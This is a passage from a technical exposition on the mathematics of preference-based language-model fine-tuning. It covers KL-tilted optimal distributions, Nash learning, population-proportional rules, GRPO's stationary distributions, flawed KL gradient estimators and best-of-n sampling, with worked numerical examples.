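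A comparable figure for people would require several annotators to judge every pair among at least three responses, but preference datasets usually have one judgement per pair. Single judgements would greatly exaggerate how often cycles occur. In the original wine-stain example, the population's preferences contain no cycle, but one judgement on each of the three pairs would form a cycle 18% of the time. Dong and colleagues' experiments use human data, but they measure how badly one reward fits, and a reward can fit badly even when there is no cycle.

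### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Some methods avoid the problem by working directly with win rates. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a form of the game-theoretic training mentioned earlier, in which two models compete. A network predicts how often people prefer one response to another. The probability that model π wins against model π' is

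P(π beats π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') p(y, y')

where p(y, y') is the rate at which y beats y'. The method looks for the model whose win rate against its strongest opponent is as high as possible. Without a KL penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average.

In the symmetric cycle, let the model give A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent that always gives A beats B and loses to C, so the model avoids losing on average only if c is at least b. Similarly, a must be at least c against an opponent that always gives B, and b must be at least a against one that always gives C. All three conditions hold only if each probability is 1/3. In a cycle with unequal majorities, the model avoids losing on average against every opponent only if each response's probability is proportional to the winning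 margin between the other two.

Practical versions keep a KL penalty for both models. Against a fixed opponent, a response's reward is simply its win rate against that opponent, so the best reply is a tilted distribution. At equilibrium the opponent is identical to the model itself, which gives

π(y) = ref(y) exp(w(y)/β) / Z, with w(y) = Σ π(y') p(y, y')

Identity preference optimisation also uses average win rates as rewards, but it computes them against fixed alternatives, whereas here the rewards change with the model. Solving the equation numerically for the cycle, with the original reference probabilities, gives the following results.

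| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward from balanced comparisons, any β | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Nash, β = 1 | 0.618 | 0.276 | 0.106 |
| Nash, β = 0.1 | 0.603 | 0.174 | 0.223 |
| Nash, β = 0.01 | 0.358 | 0.298 | 0.344 |
| Nash, no penalty | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

With a single reward, the cycle has the same effect as a lack of preference, so fine-tuning leaves the reference model unchanged. The distribution does depend on the cycle under Nash learning, but the reference model still influences it strongly at β = 0.1.

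If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the two approaches become identical when the payoff is the log odds of winning instead of the probability, an option Ye and colleagues note. The log odds equal r(y) − r(y'), so the game separates into an ordinary reward problem for each model, and the tilted distribution solves both.

The maximal lottery always chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one, so it would give blue every time in the colour example. Adding exact copies of a response does not change the total probability of the answer they express. Without a penalty, the method has the lowest possible worst-case distortion from single comparisons, apart from terms that become negligible when users choose decisively.

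It lacks monotonicity, the requirement that a response never lose probability because more people support it. Suppose each majority in the cycle is 60%, and one annotator in ten moves A from just below B to just above it. A now beats B 70% of the time, but A's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/4 while C's rises to 1/2. This happens because an opponent now has more reason to give A, and C beats A.

Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies can still affect the lottery, however close they are. If people prefer a new wording of A to the original by 51% to 49% and otherwise treat the two alike, the original's probability in the symmetric cycle falls from 1/3 to zero and the new wording gets the 1/3 instead.

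Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without a penalty. They prove that, when there are no ties, the solution assigns probability to more than one response exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They also prove that, for small panels, such a winner becomes increasingly unlikely as responses are added. But whenever a winner exists, a minority's favourite receives no probability, even if the minority is almost half of the population. In one of their examples, a response that wins only 51%, 52% and 53% of comparisons with its three rivals receives all of the probability.

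### Probability in proportion to population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim to give each response a probability equal to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise comparisons don't determine these shares exactly. If half of the people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie and the favourites are A and C. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but the favourites are then B and C.

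The comparisons do give an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is y chooses it over every alternative, so their share cannot exceed y's lowest win rate. Calling this rate u(y), the proposed rule is

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(y')

In the symmetric cycle, every response's lowest win rate is 1/3, so each receives a probability of 1/3. In the colour example, the lowest win rates are 40% for red, 60% for blue and zero for green. The rule therefore gives red 40% and blue 60%, the same as the shares of people who rank each first. For the original wine-stain comparisons, the rule gives A 17%, B 28% and C 56%, close to the 14%, 29% and 57% of the implicit preference distribution.

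The rule is monotone, and it limits the gain from dishonest voting. A group that makes up a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its other preferences. But the rule does not always choose the Condorcet winner, and no rule can do so while giving every group's favourite a positive probability. If three people in five prefer blue and two prefer red, blue is the Condorcet winner, and a rule that always chooses blue gives red a probability of zero.

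Copies also distort the result. If red has two wordings that people like equally, each has a lowest win rate of 40%. Red's total probability rises from 40% to 57%, and blue's falls to 43%.

The table compares the rules without a KL penalty.

| Property | Single reward | Maximal lottery | Population-proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses a Condorcet winner | No | Yes | No |
| More support never lowers a response's probability | Yes | No | Yes |
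| Every group's favourite receives some probability | No | No | Yes |
| Exact copies leave an answer's total unchanged | No | Yes | No |

All three rules respect a unanimous preference if the developer can set each response's reward or win rates separately.

Kim and colleagues tested their rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations beat randomly chosen films 60% of the time, compared with 78% for a single reward and 77% for Nash learning. However, it gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, whereas the other two methods gave some people's favourites no probability. Another version of the rule has a parameter that gradually shifts probability toward the response with the highest u(y), and changing this parameter moved the results between these two outcomes.

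The difference was smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 52,000 prompts with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For groups that wanted different levels of expertise, the lowest share was 14% of the proportional amount under the new rule and 13% under DPO. For groups with different tastes in style, it was 50% under the new rule and 38% under DPO. GPT-4.1 also sorted the responses into groups, and the researchers think its sorting errors obscured some of the effect.

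### The case for keeping one reward

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the alternatives have little to correct. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that in this case, without a KL penalty, every objective based on an increasing function of the win rate has the same optimum.

A single reward also takes less computation to use. Ranking 1,000 responses requires 1,000 scores, while comparing every pair requires 499,500 predictions. Many cycles in small samples are accidental, so putting all the responses on one scale can remove noise that a pairwise method might fit as real disagreement.

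Pairwise models may still predict choices better. Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same starting networks on the same data, then tested how often each picked the better response.

| Starting model | Predictor | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Single reward | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2B | Pairwise | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
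| Llama-3-8B | Single reward | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Pairwise | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The pairwise network's clear gain is in reasoning, where correct answers should beat incorrect ones and cycles are least likely. The network probably benefits from processing both answers together, so its advantage is only weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

Zhang and Ranganath also found that how well training optimised an objective predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. A developer whose training falls well short of its target may therefore gain more by improving the training than by replacing the reward.

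Halpern and colleagues describe a compromise that fits several rewards so that their combined choices match the comparison rates. Three rewards, one for each ranking in the symmetric cycle, reproduce its two-thirds majorities almost exactly if each reward gives A, B and C very different values. If the developer tunes a model to each reward at a small β and picks one of the three models at random for each answer, users receive A, B and C about equally often.

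## Whether training reaches this distribution

A trained network matches the tilted distribution only if four conditions hold, and no language model meets all four exactly. The network must be able to represent any distribution over responses, and training must continue until J stops rising. What the network learns about one prompt must not affect its answers to another, and each update must follow the true gradient of the KL penalty.

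### How the assumptions fail

Because one set of weights serves every prompt, a network might in the extreme case give the same response distribution for two different prompts. The best such distribution minimises the average of KL(π || π*) over the two prompts, and is a logarithmic pool of the two targets, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. Suppose the exact optimum gives a detailed answer 80% of the time for one prompt and 20% for the other. The network then gives detailed answers 50% of the time if the prompts are equally common, and 67% if the first is three times as common.

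Optimisation is incomplete partly because a model learns only from responses it samples. Response D has a reference probability of one in a million but should make up 23% of answers at β = 0.5. If training draws 10,000 responses to that prompt from a model still close to the reference, D has about a 1% chance of appearing even once. Training can therefore find the best mixture of A, B and C without ever sampling D.

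The gradient of the penalty can also be wrong because of a programming choice. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this in several open-source projects. The penalty is the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over the model's own responses, so a change to the model alters both the logarithm and how often each response enters the average. Some programs sample responses and then differentiate only the logarithm. On average this gives

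Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The supposed penalty then adds noise to the updates and has no other effect.

A more popular estimate, often called K3, is log(π(y)/ref(y)) + ref(y)/π(y) − 1. The extra terms average to zero and generally make the estimate less noisy, but their derivative averages to −Σ ref(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(ref || π). Training with K3 as a loss therefore moves the policy toward the less extreme optimum under the reversed penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues analysed.

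Tang and Munos confirmed this in simulations with 100 possible outputs, where they could calculate the divergence between the trained model and π* exactly. With the correct gradient, the divergence fell to a level that was lower with more samples per update. With K3, it levelled off at a higher value, and the model approached the reversed optimum instead. Training a language model often introduces another error, because the program applies the penalty one token at a time and ignores how each token changes the divergence of later tokens.

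The practical effect depends on how far the model is from the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems at β = 0.001, K3 and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL divergence, probably because the two directions of the divergence nearly agree when the models are close. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models were much further apart at the start, and training with K3 made little progress. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) identifies K3 as the version used in popular algorithms such as GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that nearly every implementation of GRPO still gets the gradient wrong, and recommends subtracting the log ratio from the reward instead.

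### The distribution that GRPO approaches

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt from the current model and scores each one by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) worked out its stationary distributions, the ones that a further update would leave unchanged. They ignored clipping, which limits the size of each update in GRPO.

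The simplest case has two possible responses and groups of two. If a group contains both responses, the mean lies halfway between their rewards and the standard deviation is half the difference. The better response therefore scores 1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the size of the difference. If the group contains two copies of the same response, both score 0.

Let the better response have probability p in the current model and q in the reference model. The better response is grouped with the worse one with probability 1 − p, so its average score is 1 − p. The worse response has an average score of −p. Moving probability from the worse response to the better one therefore raises the expected score at the rate (1 − p) − (−p) = 1.

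The same move changes the penalty. GRPO uses K3, and its derivative with respect to a response's probability is 1 − ref(y)/π(y), so the penalty rises at the rate

(1 − q/p) − (1 − (1 − q)/(1 − p)) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

At a stationary point, β times this rate equals the gain of 1. Rearranging gives p² − (1 − β)p − βq = 0, and the positive solution is

p = ½ [ 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βq ) ]

In very large groups, the standard deviation is the reward difference multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). This difference cancels again, so the gain becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)). The stationary condition is then √(p(1 − p)) = β(p − q).

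To compare this with the tilt, suppose that A and C are the only responses to the wine-stain prompt and the reference model still gives A six times as often as C. The table shows the probability of C. Annotators prefer C to A 80% of the time in the second column, as before, and 52.5% of the time in the third, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1. The GRPO figures apply to both cases.

| β | Tilt, C wins 80% | Tilt, C wins 52.5% | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
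|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 15.6% | 37.8% | 62.7% |
| 0.1 | >99.999% | 31.2% | 91.6% | 99.3% |
| 0.04 | >99.999% | 67.0% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

At small β, GRPO leaves the worse response more probability than the tilt does when the preference is clear, and much less when the preference is slight. With groups of two, p is at least 1 − β for any positive q. At β = 0.04, a response that is better by 0.1 would end with a probability of at least 96% even if the reference model gave it once in a million times. The tilt would give it about once in 82,000. (Training would first have to sample it, as with D.)

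For any number of responses, Vojnovic and Yun obtain

π(y) = ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the average score of y in groups drawn from the model itself. With A, B and C, groups of two and β = 0.1, the solution is 5.8% for A, 3.1% for B and 91.1% for C. A stays ahead of B because both nearly always lose to C, so their scores are similar and the reference model's preference for A decides between them.

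Two changes to GRPO restore the tilted distribution. One multiplies each sampled penalty by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one, which corrects the direction of the divergence. The other stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because each response still counts toward its own group's mean, the rewards are multiplied by 1 − 1/G in groups of size G. Training therefore reaches the tilted distribution for a β that is slightly larger when groups are large, and twice as large in groups of two.

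### Models that cannot represent the target

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) considers the case where rewards are 1 or 0 and the network cannot represent the small-β limit of the tilt, which is the reference model conditioned on a correct answer. He distinguishes the misspecification gap, which is the distance between the target and the best distribution the network can represent, from the optimisation gap, which is the distance between that best distribution and the one training finds.

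For two models π and π', the difference in the objective is

J(π') − J(π) = [share correct under π' − share correct under π] − β [KL(π' || ref) − KL(π || ref)]

As β shrinks, the comparison depends increasingly on the first bracket. One of Dymetman's examples has five outputs, three of them correct. The first model is correct 93% of the time and divides its correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. The second is correct 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second has the higher J at any β below about 0.064. The conditioned reference model would have a higher J than either at these values of β, but it may not be available.

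A language model can easily represent a narrow distribution, since it only has to memorise one sequence of tokens. To reproduce the reference model's proportions over all correct answers, it needs the right probabilities at every point where those answers diverge. Dymetman therefore expects small β to push a limited model toward a few correct outputs, but calls this a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

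He illustrates it with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. The reference model produces a valid one about 35% of the time. The tuned model chooses the last token using only the middle one, without access to the first. Dymetman trained it by exact gradient ascent on J, with the following results.

| β | Most common sequences |
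|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The limit on the model explains only part of this collapse. A tuned model that is always valid can use at most three sequences, one for each middle token, because the middle token alone determines the last, so the limit accounts for the loss of six of the nine valid sequences. But spreading probability over three valid sequences always gives a lower KL divergence than putting it all on one of them. A single sequence is therefore not optimal for this model, and the drop from three sequences to one is due to the optimisation gap.

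Dymetman points out that models of the same kind can come much closer to the conditioned reference model. The model that minimises the divergence KL(π* || π) in the limit of small β keeps far more variety, but only 39% of its outputs are valid, barely more than for the reference model. In this example, keeping the variety loses most of the gain in accuracy. Real networks can use every earlier token, so their limits are less severe and harder to identify.

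### How developers set β

The earliest work on language models did not fix β. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the KL divergence, and after each update a controller multiplied β by

1 + 0.1 × clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

where the clip function keeps the relative error between −0.2 and 0.2. If the divergence was too high, β rose by up to 2%, and if it was too low, β fell by up to 2%. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, explains that runs with different random seeds then ended at the same divergence, which made them easier to compare. In the wine-stain example, a target of 0.57 would lead to β = 0.5. The tilted formula still describes the optimum under such a controller, with whatever β it settles on.

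Developers later returned to small fixed values of β. Lambert gives 0.05 for the open-instruct software, and Vojnovic and Yun cite 0.04 as the default for GRPO in the widely used TRL library. With rewards of 0 and 1, β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(20), or about 500 million. Dymetman suggests instead choosing a target share of correct answers and calculating β from it. To reach 90%, β would have to be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.46 if it is right half the time.

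Many recent recipes for reasoning and tool use have no KL term. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. He and his co-workers tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for models that operate a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Their main difficulty was that the model in training drifted from the slightly older copy that had generated the samples. Instability increased after 10 turns of tool use and was absent below 5. Newer methods therefore limit the distance from the copy that generated the samples, rather than from the original model.

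The tilted formula does not apply directly to these models, because without a penalty the objective does not favour any one mixture of correct answers. Lambert shows a run without a penalty in which the reward climbed over about a million samples, while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. He also cites evidence that reinforcement learning favours solutions near the starting model even without a penalty, because it trains on the model's own samples. But this tendency has no fixed β and gives no formula for the probabilities.

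### Testing the formula on a trained model

When the penalty is present, there is a direct test. It uses the earlier formula for recovering the reward, rearranged as

log( π(y)/ref(y) ) = r(y)/β − log Z

A researcher can sample many responses to one prompt, calculate the left side from the two models' token probabilities and plot it against the reward used in training. If the model has reached the optimum, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. In the wine-stain example at β = 1, the left side is −0.47 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.92 for C, and the slope is 1. GRPO with groups of two would give −0.49, 0.05 and 1.15, so the slope would be 0.78 between A and B and 1.58 between B and C.

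The plot's shape would also help identify the fault. A straight line with too shallow a slope suggests that training stopped early, and a smooth curve suggests that the algorithm is optimising a different objective. If responses with the same reward have very different heights, the network may be unable to treat them alike, or training may never have sampled some of them. The samples should come from both models, because a well-tuned model rarely produces the low-reward responses needed to measure the slope.

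Published tests on language models mostly examine weaker consequences of the formula. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which a model assigns higher probability to the response that annotators prefer. They used the tilted odds to calculate what this accuracy would be at the exact optimum. The table shows their results for four models on one validation set, with the optimum's accuracy given as the median over a range of β.

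| Model | Ranking accuracy | At the optimum | Adjusted for length | At the optimum, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gap is large, but it has several possible causes. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their probability and explains why the unadjusted figures are below 50%. The annotators' choices in the validation set may also differ from the preferences used to train these models, so a model could reach its own optimum and still score badly on this set.

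A second experiment avoids that problem by using pairs from the training data. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and looked at the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of them. The DPO loss on a pair starts at log 2, or 0.69, and the ranking changes only when the loss falls to

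−log σ(βc), where c = log( ref(loser)/ref(winner) )

For C and A, c is log 6, so at β = 0.1 the loss only has to fall to 0.61. Complete texts can differ far more in probability. If c is 50, the loss must fall to 0.007, and training usually stops long before the loss gets that low. Further training improved the rankings, but only after the model had begun to overfit.

Repeated tuning provides another test, because k rounds should have the same result as one round at β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the two procedures matched on the learned reward, but the true reward was significantly higher with several rounds. Identical distributions would have had identical true rewards, so at least one of the procedures had not reached its optimum.

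When rewards are 0 and 1, success rates are a rougher check. At the very small KL weights in the AGPO experiments described earlier, a model at the optimum would solve a given problem practically always or never, but the trained models solved many problems only on some attempts. However, these were test problems, which the models had not been trained on.

### Approximating the target by sampling

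A developer can also leave the reference model unchanged and select among its responses. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and returns one of them with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). At β = 1 and n = 2, it returns A, B and C 50%, 35% and 15% of the time, which are also their shares of the winning responses in annotators' comparisons. At n = 10 the figures are about 40%, 38% and 22%, and as n grows they converge to the tilted distribution's 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%.

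*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* proves that, for any n, soft best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference model is at most the tilted distribution's. It also gives an estimate of this divergence, log n minus the entropy of the selection weights, which can be calculated from the weights alone. On average, the estimate is at least soft best-of-n's true divergence and exceeds the tilted distribution's by less than log 2, or 0.69. An older bound, which uses only the range of the rewards, approaches 1.39 as n grows in the example at β = 1, ten times the true limit of 0.14.

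These guarantees concern the distance from the reference model, so a sampler can satisfy them without being near the target. With n = 1, the sampler returns the reference model's response, and its divergence from that model is zero. At β = 0.1, the target produces C 99.7% of the time, but ten draws from the reference model contain no C in 35% of cases, so soft best-of-10 can return it at most 65% of the time. The number of draws needed grows roughly exponentially with the target's KL divergence from the reference model, so the method is impractical for distant targets.

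Ordinary best-of-n returns the response with the highest reward. It uses only the order of the rewards, so it does not converge to the tilted distribution for a fixed β. In the example, best-of-4 gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.52. The tilted distribution with the same divergence has β = 0.52 and gives probabilities of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.45. The mean reward is 0.87 under the tilted distribution and 0.84 under best-of-4.

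Best-of-n does better when the aim is to win comparisons. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) assumes that rewards are continuous, so ties never occur, and that the response with the higher reward wins. Best-of-n then beats the reference model with probability n/(n + 1), at a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 8, the win rate is 88.9% and the divergence is 1.20. The highest win rate possible at that divergence is 89.0%. The distribution that achieves this maximum is also a tilt, but its reward is the share of the reference model's responses that a response beats.

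Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, establish when best-of-n equals the tilt by the original reward. With continuous rewards, best-of-n multiplies the reference probability by n F(r)^(n−1), where F(r) is the share of reference responses with a reward below r. This matches exp(r/β) up to a constant only if

F(r) = exp( (r − b) / (β(n − 1)) )

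for rewards up to a maximum b. In other words, the share of responses below a given reward must shrink exponentially as that reward falls further below the maximum.

They also prove a limit for long texts, assuming that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and that the reward is a sum of local terms. If the number of samples n grows as exp(mδ), where m is the number of tokens and δ is the allowed KL divergence per token, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, approaches zero. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than the text's length. The number of samples quickly becomes unmanageable. At δ = 0.1, a text of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples, and one of 200 tokens needs about 485 million.
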